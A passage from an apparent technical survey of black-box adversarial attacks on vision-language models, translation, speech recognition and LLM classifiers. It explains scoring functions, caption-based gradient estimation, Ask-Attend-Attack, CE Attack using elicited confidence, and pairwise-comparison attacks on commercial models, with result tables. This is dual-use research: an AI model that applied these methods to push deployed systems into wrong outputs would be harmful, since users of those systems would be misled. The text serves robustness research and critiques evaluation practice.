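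To measure more fairly what feedback contributes, one could run the same attack twice with the same texts, permitted changes and query budget, guiding the search with the system's real replies in one run and random replies in the other. One would then test the finished texts from both runs on the real system, and any difference in success would come from the feedback alone.

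## Turning free text into a feedback signal

An attacker who receives free text, such as a caption, needs a scoring function, a rule that turns the text into a number measuring how close it is to the attacker's goal. Labels can be checked for a match with the target, and ranked lists show how close the target is to the top, but a caption provides neither signal. In an untargeted attack, the score usually measures how different the new text is from the original, while in a targeted attack it measures how similar the new text is to text the attacker chose.

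Scoring uses no queries, because the attacker already has both texts. The choice of scoring function matters because the search keeps any input that raises the score, even if the target system has not made a mistake.

### Common scoring functions

Exact match gives 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Keyword match gives 1 if a chosen word, such as "cat", appears and 0 otherwise. Both reduce the caption to 0 or 1, so they have the same plateaus as a single label.

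Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words and divided by the length of the reference text, it becomes the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, looks for shared runs of words. Let pₙ be the share of n-word runs in the new text that also occur in the reference. Then

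BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where b is below 1 if the new text is shorter than the reference. If the two texts share no run of four words, this basic version gives 0, however many single words they have in common.

The related measure chrF uses runs of characters, usually up to six. With P for the average share of the new text's runs that occur in the reference, and R for the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the new text,

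chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. If the reference word is "sofa", "sofas" gets most of the credit under chrF and none under BLEU, but "couch" gets almost none under either.

Embedding similarity is meant to account for synonyms. A text encoder turns two texts into lists of numbers, and the attacker computes the cosine of the angle between the lists. The score depends on the encoder, and unrelated texts don't necessarily score near zero.

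The attacker can instead give both texts to a judge model, a language model used to rate another model's output, which returns a number. Finally, the attacker can use a benchmark's existing metric for the task, such as the share of questions answered correctly.

### Four captions of the dog photograph

The table compares four invented captions with the original, "a brown dog lying on a sofa". The last column gives the F1 score for content words only (in the original, "brown", "dog", "lying" and "sofa"). This is the harmonic mean of the share of the new caption's content words that are in the original and the share of the original's content words that are in the new caption. For an untargeted attacker, a high word error rate or a low score in the last two columns looks like success.

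| New caption | Correct? | Contains "dog" | Word error rate | BLEU | Content-word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog rests on a couch | yes | yes | 0.43 | 0 | 0.29 |
| a brown cat lying on a sofa | no | no | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| no brown dog lying on a sofa | no | yes | 0.14 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| a red bus on a street | no | no | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

A hill climber guided by word error rate would replace the wrong caption about a cat with the correct paraphrase and record the change as progress. BLEU gives the paraphrase and the caption about a bus the same score. The negated caption gets a perfect F1 score because "no" is not a content word. The keyword test does best here, misjudging only the negated caption, but it would also count "a brown puppy lying on a sofa" as an error.

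An embedding should place the paraphrase closer to the original than the text about the bus, but the negation is harder to separate from the original. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, cite evidence that models combining images and text may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. An encoder that mainly captures which words occur will place "no brown dog" very near "a brown dog".

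### A task score as a verdict

An attacker can avoid following a doubtful score by asking only whether it has reached zero. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *B-AVIBench*, did this to test 14 open vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in text, on tasks such as captioning, counting objects and reading documents. With M for the task's metric and y for the correct answer, the verdict is

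φ(x′) = +1 if M(f(x′), y) = 0, and −1 otherwise.

This lets the attacker run the Boundary Attack without further changes. The attacker first adds more and more random noise, for up to 100 queries, until the metric falls to zero. The attacker then uses the rest of a 1,500-query budget to remove as much noise as possible while keeping the metric at zero, using the Boundary Attack and two later methods of the same kind.

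Counting an attack as successful only when the F1 score is zero can be both too strict and too loose. Suppose a model has to extract the shop, date and total from a receipt. If noise makes it misread the date and total but not the shop, the score stays above zero and the attack counts as a failure. If the model gets all three right but in a format the grader doesn't recognise, the score is zero and the attack wrongly counts as a success. Questions the model already gets wrong on the clean image also start at zero, so testers have to leave them out.

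A caption's score depends on what the metric counts as a match. Even "a red bus on a street" shares "a" and "on" with the original, so a metric that counts single shared words scores all four captions above zero. BLEU requires a shared run of four words, so it gives zero to the bus caption but also to the correct paraphrase.

### A gradient estimated from captions

Zhao and colleagues wanted a model to describe a photograph with a chosen sentence, such as one about an astronaut on a horse. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, but the construction shows clearly how a score for text can replace a classifier's confidence. Let f(x) be the caption of image x, t the target sentence and E a text encoder. The feedback signal is

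s(x) = E(f(x)) · E(t).

The attacker sends N slightly altered copies of the image, reads the captions, and weights each random change u by its effect on the signal:

g = (1/(Nσ)) Σ (s(x + σuₙ) − s(x)) · uₙ

This is the estimator used on classifier scores, with text similarity in place of the margin. The attacker moves the image along g and then clips every pixel to within 8 levels of its original value on the 0–255 scale. Each step used 100 queries.

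Suppose the target is "a cat sleeping in a basket" and the current caption has a similarity of 0.45 to it. Of 100 altered copies, 96 get the same caption. Two get "a brown dog lying on a bed", at 0.46, one gets "a dog on a couch", at 0.44, and one gets "a cat lying on a sofa", at 0.62. Each copy is weighted by its change in similarity, so the 96 with unchanged captions contribute nothing. The other four weights are 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.17, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the one change that produced a caption mentioning a cat.

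If all 100 captions stay the same, every difference is zero, so g is also zero. The attacker learns from these queries only that this caption is stable at this distance.

Using smaller changes makes this worse. Zhao and colleagues note that the estimate becomes unbiased as σ approaches zero and N grows without limit, but that result is for functions with a gradient to estimate. Here, a small enough change to almost any image leaves the caption the same, so the true gradient of s is zero. The method needs σ to be large enough that some noisy copies get different captions. It then in effect estimates the slope of the average similarity over many such copies, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with ranks.

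The starting point helps for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues generate a picture of the target sentence with a public image generator. They then alter the photograph until a surrogate image encoder represents it much like that picture, and start the queries from the altered photograph. The table gives the average similarity between the model's replies and the target sentences at each stage.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | After transfer | After queries |
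|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

In the first column, replies about unaltered photographs scored between 0.39 and 0.46, even though each target was an unrelated caption picked at random from another dataset. Measured against that baseline, LLaVA's final score of 0.542 is a gain of about 0.15. How much the queries added varied greatly between models. On Img2Prompt they added 0.315 after transfer had added only 0.015, while on UniDiffuser they added 0.043 after transfer had added 0.298.

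An average similarity score doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. A value of 0.6 could mean that every reply was loosely related to its target, or that a few matched it closely and most didn't. The scores are also not an independent check, because they come from five text encoders of the CLIP family, the same family Zhao and colleagues name for their surrogates.

### Ask, Attend, Attack

In *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024), Zeng, Wang and colleagues objected that the method of Zhao and colleagues was not really black-box, because it used the target model's own image encoder as the surrogate. They also found that turning the target text into a generated picture could lose the text's meaning. For the target "a man is watching tv", the generator drew an accurate picture. The captioner described that picture as a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant, so even a perfect imitation of it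 would have produced the wrong text.

Their attack scores the output text directly and needs no gradient. It has three stages.

**Ask** finds a target sentence that the captioner is likely to produce. The attacker picks a theme, such as "photograph", and queries the captioner with randomly altered copies of the image. The attacker keeps the copies whose captions share more words or synonyms with the theme, recombines them, and collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the surviving captions in a dictionary. For "photograph", the dictionary averaged about 52 words when pixel values could change by an average of 10 levels, and about 88 when they could change by an average of 25. The attacker then writes the target sentence from these words, which should be easier to elicit than arbitrary words because the captioner has already used them for images close to the original.

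**Attend** decides where to change the image. A surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, produces a heatmap A with values from 0 to 1, which are high where the image matters most for the class closest to the target sentence. The first altered copies have pixel values

x(i) + r · A(i) · η,

where r is a random number between −1 and 1 and η sets the overall range. A pixel with A = 0.8 can therefore move four times as far as one with A = 0.2. The surrogate does nothing else, and Zeng and colleagues found that several different classifiers gave similar heatmaps.

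**Attack** searches for the altered image by differential evolution, a method that builds new candidates from differences between existing ones. For a member x of the population, the attacker computes

v = x + 0.7(x_a − x_b) + 0.7(x_best − x),

where x_a and x_b are two random members and x_best is the one whose caption is closest to the target. If a pixel value is 100 in x, 104 in x_a, 98 in x_b and 110 in x_best, it becomes 100 + 4.2 + 7 = 111.2. The attacker takes each value from v with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise leaves it as it was in x, then queries the resulting image. The new image replaces x if its caption is at least as close to the target in embedding similarity.

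On a plateau, where the caption doesn't change, the old and new images tie, and the new one replaces the old because it only has to score at least as well. The population can therefore drift across the plateau until one member gets a different caption, whereas the gradient estimate there is zero and gives no direction. This drift takes many queries. With 40 members and an average of 46 rounds, the last stage alone uses about 1,900, and Zeng and colleagues name the query count as a main limitation.

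The table shows their results on the captioner ViT-GPT2, with an average change of up to 25 levels per pixel value. CLIP is the embedding similarity that guided the last stage. METEOR matches words along with their stems and synonyms, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions.

| Attack | METEOR | BLEU | CLIP | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.240 | 0.640 | 0.156 |
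| Zhao and colleagues' method, CLIP image encoder | 0.221 | 0.264 | 0.651 | 0.167 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method, target's own image encoder | 0.433 | 0.411 | 0.832 | 0.350 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack with random target words | 0.398 | 0.384 | 0.795 | 0.412 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack, complete | 0.696 | 0.658 | 0.952 | 0.634 |

The three measures that did not guide the last stage rose along with the CLIP score, which is good evidence that the captions really moved toward their targets. The second row supports the objection about access, since the older method did barely better than no attack when it lacked the target's own encoder.

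The fourth row shows that the new attack depends heavily on a convenient target. With random words, it does worse than the third row on three of the four measures. When the target was "a bird is flying through air", which was built from the dictionary, the captioner produced almost exactly that sentence, but for "a giraffe is eating grass", which used no dictionary words, it produced "a person is cutting a piece of food". An attacker who needs a particular sentence should expect results closer to the random-word row than to the last one.

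The reported spread of the results also contains an error. The complete attack's CLIP score is reported with a mean of 0.952 and a standard deviation of 0.29, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.23, even in a sample of ten.

### What a judge model adds

Recent work often uses a judge model to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARK, an attack that trains a small network to produce good starting points. From a photograph and a target image, the network produces, in four passes, a change that makes surrogate encoders represent the photograph more like the target. An existing attack, PRAFAttack, then refines this change with the surrogates' gradients.

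On six open vision-language models, 50 steps from such a start succeeded on 63.4% of image pairs, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from random noise. Training the network takes a lot of computation up front. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that, with a larger set of surrogates, it reduces total computation only after about 22,000 images.

The target system's replies are used only to grade the final result of this search, not to guide it. The target system describes the altered photograph and the target image in at most 20 words each, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from Alibaba, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counts as success.

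The judge should prioritize the main subject, ignore fine details, and not lower the rating much for extra information that doesn't contradict the other text, according to its instructions. Ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 mean "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details", and ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean related but not highly similar. The success threshold is therefore on the boundary between two bands.

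A judge following these instructions to compare the four captions with the original should give the paraphrase at least 0.8, the cat caption perhaps 0.3 to 0.5, and the bus caption 0.2 or less. The instructions don't make clear how to score the negation, which has the same main subject and differs by one small word but contradicts the original. The rule about extra information also causes a problem for targeted attacks, because "A dog on a sofa beside a red bus" could score well against "a red bus" even though the system still describes the dog correctly.

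Shahgir and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, rate the same 36,000 pairs of captions. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.937, but the second judge's were 0.116 higher on average. The table shows how the choice of judge affected the success rates in one test, averaged over the six models.

| Judge | PRAFAttack | PRAFAttack with SPARK | Gain |
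|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.6% | 76.2% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4% | 85.3% | 2.9 points |

Changing the judge raised the success rate by almost ten points on the same images and captions, while the attack itself improved it by three or four points. A high correlation can't rule out such a shift, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. The two attacks rank in the same order under both judges, so comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between papers.

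The judge does have one advantage over embeddings, in that it seems to score texts with little in common near zero. An older attack, AnyAttack, had almost no effect in these tests and got an average rating of 0.05. With encoders, replies about unaltered images scored 0.39 to 0.46 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 0.64 in Zeng and colleagues' tests. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would therefore mean something different in each case.

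Using a judge to guide a search would be harder than using it to grade the result. If the judge rates in steps of 0.1, many captions get the same rating, which creates new plateaus for the attacker. The judge may also rate the same pair differently a second time, adding to any random variation in the target system's replies.

### Translation and the meaning of the input

An attack on a translation system changes words in the input, so the correct translation may change too. Suppose a system translates "The dog did not bite the child" into French as "Le chien n'a pas mordu l'enfant". An attacker deletes "not", and the system returns "Le chien a mordu l'enfant" ("The dog bit the child"). The meaning is very different, but the system has translated the new sentence correctly. If the attacker had left "not" in place and only misspelled "bite", the same output would be a serious error.

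An attack on translation therefore has to meet two conditions: the altered source must keep the original meaning, and the output must be a wrong translation of it. Common metrics measure only how much worse the output matches the original reference. With T for the translation system, x and x′ for the original and altered source, and r for a reference translation of x, the relative decrease in BLEU is usually

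RDBLEU = (BLEU(T(x), r) − BLEU(T(x′), r)) / BLEU(T(x), r).

RDBLEU is the fraction of the original BLEU score lost. If BLEU falls from 0.40 to 0.10, RDBLEU is 0.75. RDchrF is the same measure with chrF in place of BLEU.

A legitimate change of wording can also cause a large drop in BLEU. In the table of captions, replacing the third of seven words lowered BLEU from 1 to 0.49, an RDBLEU of 0.51. Replacing the last word instead would give an RDBLEU of 0.19. If an attacker swaps a source word for a synonym and the system translates it differently but correctly, BLEU still falls, by an amount that depends partly on the word's position.

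Wang and colleagues report that TDOA, their attack based on clusters of labels, beat earlier results on translation by up to 0.64 in RDBLEU and 0.62 in RDchrF. On the formula's scale, a lead of 0.64 would be very large, such as the difference between removing 20% of the BLEU score and removing 84%. Typical leads may be much smaller.

The agreement between the two metrics adds little support. Both compare the output with the same reference, so both would fall if the altered source meant something else, even if the translation were correct. A better test would compare the output with a translation of the altered sentence by someone who has not seen the system's output. Readers would also check whether the original and altered sentences mean the same thing. An embedding threshold on the source cannot replace this check, because deleting "not" may hardly change the similarity.

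### Attacking a transcript

Speech recognition has a similar problem, but the attacker can change the recording gradually, as with an image. The Boundary Attack needs only the final transcript if it uses a word-error criterion, which Brendel and colleagues suggested but did not test.

Suppose a recording says "turn off the kitchen light", and the attacker wants a word error rate of at least 0.4. The attacker adds noise until the system returns a transcript such as "turn of the chicken light", with two of five words wrong. The attacker then follows the random walk toward the clean recording and keeps a move only if at least two words are still wrong. The distance between the two recordings is the Euclidean norm of their difference, with each recording stored as a list of sound-pressure values.

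For such a short command, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.2, so most small changes to the recording leave it the same. The walk can still work because it uses only whether the transcript passes the test. But passing is a poor measure of harm. "Turn on the kitchen light" reverses the command but would fail, with an error rate of 0.2, while "Turn of the kitchen lights" would pass, with a rate of 0.4, although its meaning is clear.

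A targeted version avoids this by accepting only the exact transcript "turn on the kitchen light". The attacker starts from a recording of someone saying those words and moves it toward the original recording as long as the system still returns that transcript. Exact match works here because one wrong word can change the command.

The attacker or tester also has to check what listeners hear. If people still hear "on" in the final recording, the transcript is correct and the attack has failed. If they can't make out any words, the noise has destroyed the command, and there is no longer a correct transcript to compare with the system's output.

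### When the search exploits the score

A scoring function that works well on ordinary texts may fail on texts found by a search, because the search selects for high scores. Zhao and colleagues report a clear case from the transfer stage, where they used the surrogate to alter a photograph to match either the target sentence itself or a picture generated from that sentence. The middle column shows the similarity between image and sentence according to one CLIP surrogate, and the last column shows how closely BLIP's replies matched the target sentence before any queries.

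| Image | Similarity on the surrogate | Similarity of BLIP's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.142 | 0.450 |
| Generated picture of the sentence | 0.313 | not reported |
| Photograph matched to the sentence | 0.570 | 0.483 |
| Photograph matched to the generated picture | 0.302 | 0.755 |

The photograph matched directly to the sentence scored almost twice as high on the surrogate as a picture of what the sentence describes, but it hardly affected BLIP. Zhao and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning the search found changes that suit the surrogate's similarity measure and little else. A surrogate score well above that of a genuine example is a useful warning sign of overfitting.

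Random error in the score has a similar effect. Suppose a judge's ratings have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker obtains 100 captions whose true similarity to the target is 0.3. The highest rating will be about 0.55 on average, above a success threshold of 0.5, although no caption is better than the others. A tester can remove this bias by rating the chosen caption again with a scorer that was not used in the search. The new scorer should also be of a different kind, since two encoders with similar training may share weaknesses.

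Different metrics often give different estimates of how much an attack damages the output. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) transferred adversarial images from a surrogate model to a BLIP captioner and scored the captions with five metrics. ROUGE-L measures how many words appear in the same order as in the reference caption, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. The table gives the scores before the attack and after three of the attacks they tested.

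| Measure | No attack | ETU | VLAttack | MAA | Relative fall under MAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 39.28 | 34.70 | 34.74 | 22.82 | 42% |
| METEOR | 30.66 | 27.66 | 28.24 | 21.88 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 59.63 | 55.63 | 56.19 | 47.85 | 20% |
| CIDEr | 131.43 | 128.57 | 114.12 | 84.03 | 36% |
| SPICE | 23.46 | 22.21 | 21.09 | 15.91 | 32% |

MAA is the strongest attack by every measure, but its effect ranges from a fifth to more than two fifths depending on the measure. ETU looks slightly stronger than VLAttack by the first three measures, though a paper that reported only BLEU would show a tie. VLAttack is clearly stronger by CIDEr and SPICE.

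For a targeted attack, a shuffled-caption baseline tests whether each attacked image's caption matches its own target sentence better than it matches other targets. The tester pairs each caption with the target sentence of another image and scores the new pairs. The useful measure is the average score of the correct pairs minus that of the shuffled pairs.

Suppose that captions of unaltered images have an average similarity of 0.45 to the targets, captions of attacked images average 0.62, and the shuffled pairs average 0.58. The attack seems to have raised similarity by 0.17, but only 0.04 of the attacked images' score is specific to the right target. The search may have pushed every caption toward vague phrases, such as "a picture of an object", that the encoder places near almost everything. Zhao et al. and Zeng et al. report clean-image baselines, which show how unrelated captions score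 but can't reveal this problem, because it appears only in captions produced under attack.

People can check whether the output is wrong for the input, which none of these numbers measures directly. They should see the altered input and the output without knowing which attack produced them. They should check reported failures as well as reported successes, because a scorer can miss real errors such as the negated caption. Suppose an automatic scorer counts 60% of attacks as successful. If people find that 20% of those successes are false and 5% of the supposed failures are real errors, the corrected success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. If they checked only 100 successes, the 20% figure could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

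## Asking the target system for confidence or comparisons

Encoders and judge models score a reply from outside the target system, but an attacker who can write the prompt as well as alter the input can also ask the target system how sure it is. Text-only output omits a language model's word probabilities, but the model can still write "80% sure" when prompted. The attacker can use that number as a score to optimize, but it is useful only if it changes with the hidden probabilities when the input changes slightly.

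### Confidence from repeated guesses

CE Attack, one of the methods compared with TDOA, applies this idea to text classification. It was introduced in *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) and uses two prompts for each altered text. In the first, the attacker asks the model for several guesses at the label (20 for film reviews and news, six for yes-or-no questions). In the second, the attacker repeats the guesses and asks for a confidence in each, chosen from "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" and "Lowest".

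The attacker combines the replies into one score per class. On the simplest reading of the formula, every class starts with a weight of 1, and each guess adds between 1 point ("Lowest") and 5 points ("Highest") to the class it names. With α_c for the weight of class c, the score is

μ_c = α_c / Σ α_j,

where the sum runs over all classes. This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1.

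Suppose a model makes four guesses about a film review. Three are "positive", with High, Medium and Medium confidence, and one is "negative", with Medium confidence. Each label starts with a weight of 1, and each guess adds 4 if its confidence is High or 3 if it is Medium. The weights are 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 11 for "positive" and 1 + 3 = 4 for "negative", so "positive" scores 11/15, or 0.73. The attacker replaces one word with a synonym, and one of the Medium "positive" guesses switches to "negative". The weights become 8 and 7, and the score falls to 0.53. The label is still "positive", so an attacker who saw only the label would learn nothing from this change. CE Attack keeps the substitution and goes on to the next word.

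The attack chooses up to five words at random and tries a list of synonyms for each, as long as the text's similarity to the original stays at or above 0.84. The label-only attack of Maheshwary and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting with many changes and then undoing them.

In one example from Formento and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The score for "negative" started at 0.13. It rose to 0.33 when "blithely" replaced "refreshingly", then to 0.78 when "heed" replaced "look", which changed the label. The label alone would not have shown that the first substitution made progress. But "a blithely serious heed at young women" is barely English, and without "refreshingly", the original's clearest word of praise, a reader might also find it less positive.

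### Calibration and sensitivity

Formento and colleagues first tested whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of those that are correct and conf_m their average confidence. An error of 0 is perfect. Another reported measure, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 if the scores rank the examples perfectly and 0.5 if they rank them at random. The table covers two open models on SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news in four topics) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning).

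| Model and dataset | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 0.126 | 0.970 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 0.138 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.049 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 0.154 | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 0.122 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.130 | 0.636 |

The lowest calibration error comes with one of the weakest rankings. Llama-3-8B answered about 60% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If it had reported that same figure as its confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, and an attacker would have seen the same number for every input. Calibration is measured across many texts, but an attacker needs a score that moves in the right direction when one word of a single text changes, and a well-calibrated model may not provide it.

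Repeated guesses help because they give the score more possible values. When Formento and colleagues asked for one guess and one number between 0 and 1 instead, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on SST-2 and from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA. The new prompt also raised the model's accuracy without an attack on StrategyQA from 60% to 65%, which may explain part of the drop there.

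An attacker can also estimate confidence without asking for it, by sending the same text 20 times with random sampling switched on and counting the labels. On Llama-3-8B, these estimates were better calibrated than stated confidence for SST-2 and AG News but much worse calibrated for StrategyQA. The method needs 20 queries to score each altered text, which rules it out for most attacks.

### Success rates and query counts

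The table compares CE Attack with two label-only attacks, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which also make many changes first.

| Model and dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CE Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
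| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

CE Attack has the highest success rate in every row, beating the better rival by 2 to 16 percentage points. Formento and colleagues also report that it needs far fewer queries, but this depends on which queries one counts. In the next table, for Llama-3-8B, the last column shows queries per success, which is the average number of queries over all texts divided by the success rate.

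| Dataset and attack | Queries in a successful attack | Queries per text, failures included | Queries spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextHoaxer | 171 | 25.0 | 296 |
| SST-2, SSPAttack | 83 | 11.1 | 114 |
| SST-2, CE Attack | 26 | 21.8 | 111 |
| AG News, TextHoaxer | 100 | 24.2 | 125 |
| AG News, SSPAttack | 153 | 43.5 | 163 |
| AG News, CE Attack | 42 | 42.9 | 139 |
| StrategyQA, TextHoaxer | 52 | 19.2 | 78 |
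| StrategyQA, SSPAttack | 20 | 8.0 | 27 |
| StrategyQA, CE Attack | 11 | 8.5 | 19 |

On SST-2, a successful CE Attack takes less than a third as many queries as a successful SSPAttack, but when queries from failed attempts are included, the two use almost the same number per success. This is because SSPAttack stops quickly if its first heavy change doesn't alter the label, while CE Attack tries all its candidates before it fails.

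The query counts also seem to treat CE Attack's two prompts as one query. In a test with one synonym for each of five words, the average on AG News was 5.7 queries, which fits one count for the original text and one for each altered version. A label-only attacker needs only one prompt per text. Counted in prompts, CE Attack would therefore need more per success than SSPAttack on all three datasets, although it gets more successes from the same set of texts.

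A larger search makes the attack stronger. When Formento and colleagues raised the number of synonyms per word from 1 to 50, success on Llama-3-8B rose from 8% to 33% on SST-2 and from 13% to 62% on StrategyQA. On GPT-4o, CE Attack succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 texts, and a version with more synonyms, more replaceable words and a ranking of the words by importance reached 28.4%. SSPAttack succeeded on 5.3%. The 14.6% and 5.3% figures fit a test of 100 texts, with 14 successes for CE Attack and 5 for SSPAttack.

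Nearly all of these tests ran with random sampling switched off. With sampling on, CE Attack's success rate against Mistral-7B on AG News rose from 38.3% to 78.4%, while SSPAttack's fell from 20.0% to 10.8%. Some of CE Attack's extra successes may be accidental, because a model with sampling on sometimes gives a wrong label by chance, and an attack that stops at the first wrong label counts it as a success.

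### Confidence that hardly moves

The stated confidence of language models is hard to shift. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, had models answer general, medical and reasoning questions and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They also tested models on altered SST-2 texts from an existing collection of adversarial examples. These texts made the models less accurate but lowered their average confidence by at most 5%.

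Obadinma and Zhu then ran searches that used the stated confidence as feedback while substituting synonyms, adding typing errors, and swapping or removing words. These searches lowered confidence on from under 5% to about 85% of the questions, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. The average drop on those questions was about 20 points. Deleting words one after another had little effect on confidence. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, although the answers changed more and more often.

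Models also rarely state a low confidence, so the score tends to stay near the top of the scale as the attacker changes the input. The wording of the prompt can change this. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was asked for an answer and a percentage on one set of questions, its average confidence was 94.7%, and a search over synonym substitutions lowered its confidence on only 3.5% of the questions. When the prompt asked for a confidence at every step of the reasoning, the average was 69.5% and the same search lowered it on 44.5% of the questions. However, a score that moves more doesn't necessarily give the attacker better feedback, because it can also move for reasons unrelated to the attack.

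Another difficulty with asking for a percentage is that it refers to whatever answer the model has just given. If the reply changes from "dog, 90%" to "cat, 90%", the attack has succeeded even though the percentage is the same. In one test on Llama-3-8B, a search that swapped, removed and replaced words lowered average confidence only from 87.1% to 83.1%, but it changed 57.1% of the answers that had been correct. CE Attack avoids this problem by tracking the weight of one fixed class, regardless of which class is ahead.

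### Comparing two images

Ratings work even less well for small changes to a photograph. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tested them on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model whose true scores they could read. They guided the Square Attack with the true score for the correct class and, at each step, asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 its confidence that the image contained a dog. Nearly all the ratings were 0, 5 or 95, so an attacker who followed them would have missed most of the small improvements the attack was making.

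An attacker can also ask the model to compare two images instead of rating one. To attack a picture of a dog, the attacker changes a random square of the current image, sends the old and new versions together, and asks which is less likely to contain a dog. If the model picks the new version, the attacker keeps it. Comparisons are enough because hill climbing only requires identifying the better of two candidates.

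Zhang and colleagues compared these choices with the same Qwen model's true scores and found that the choices agreed with them on average. The model sometimes preferred the worse image, but only when the two scores were close. More often, it rejected a change that would have helped.

Accepting a harmful change hurts the attack more than rejecting a helpful one, which only wastes a query. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed squares lower the "dog" score by one unit and the other 80 raise it by one unit. A model that accepts half of the helpful changes and 5% of the harmful ones moves the score down by 10 units and up by 4, a net gain of 6 for the attacker. If it accepts 15% of the harmful ones, the score moves up by 12 instead of 4, for a net loss of 2. The errors on the Qwen model were mostly rejections of helpful changes, so they did less damage. Closed models accepted changes more readily,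 but outsiders can't tell how many of those changes helped without the models' true scores.

The model can also choose correctly without knowing its own confidence. In one printed example, an OpenAI model compared two versions of a photograph of a fish and wrote that it chose the new one because a purple square covered the middle of the fish. The prompt required the choice before the reason, so the reason may not explain the choice. But the model could answer such a question by looking for visible damage. The attack allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the bound in the caption attacks of Zhao and colleagues, so the squares can be noticeable.

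### Results on 57 photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on ten models from 2024 and 2025, with a budget of 1,000 queries and 57 ImageNet photographs that all ten models recognised correctly. An untargeted attack succeeded if the model answered "no" when asked at the end whether the image contained the object named by its label.

They also tried a transferred start, using three public image encoders as surrogates to alter each photograph before sending anything to the target system. In one version of the attack, they then refined the altered photograph by asking the target system for comparisons. The last column shows what an attack could achieve with the model's log-probabilities, where available.

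| Model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
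| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

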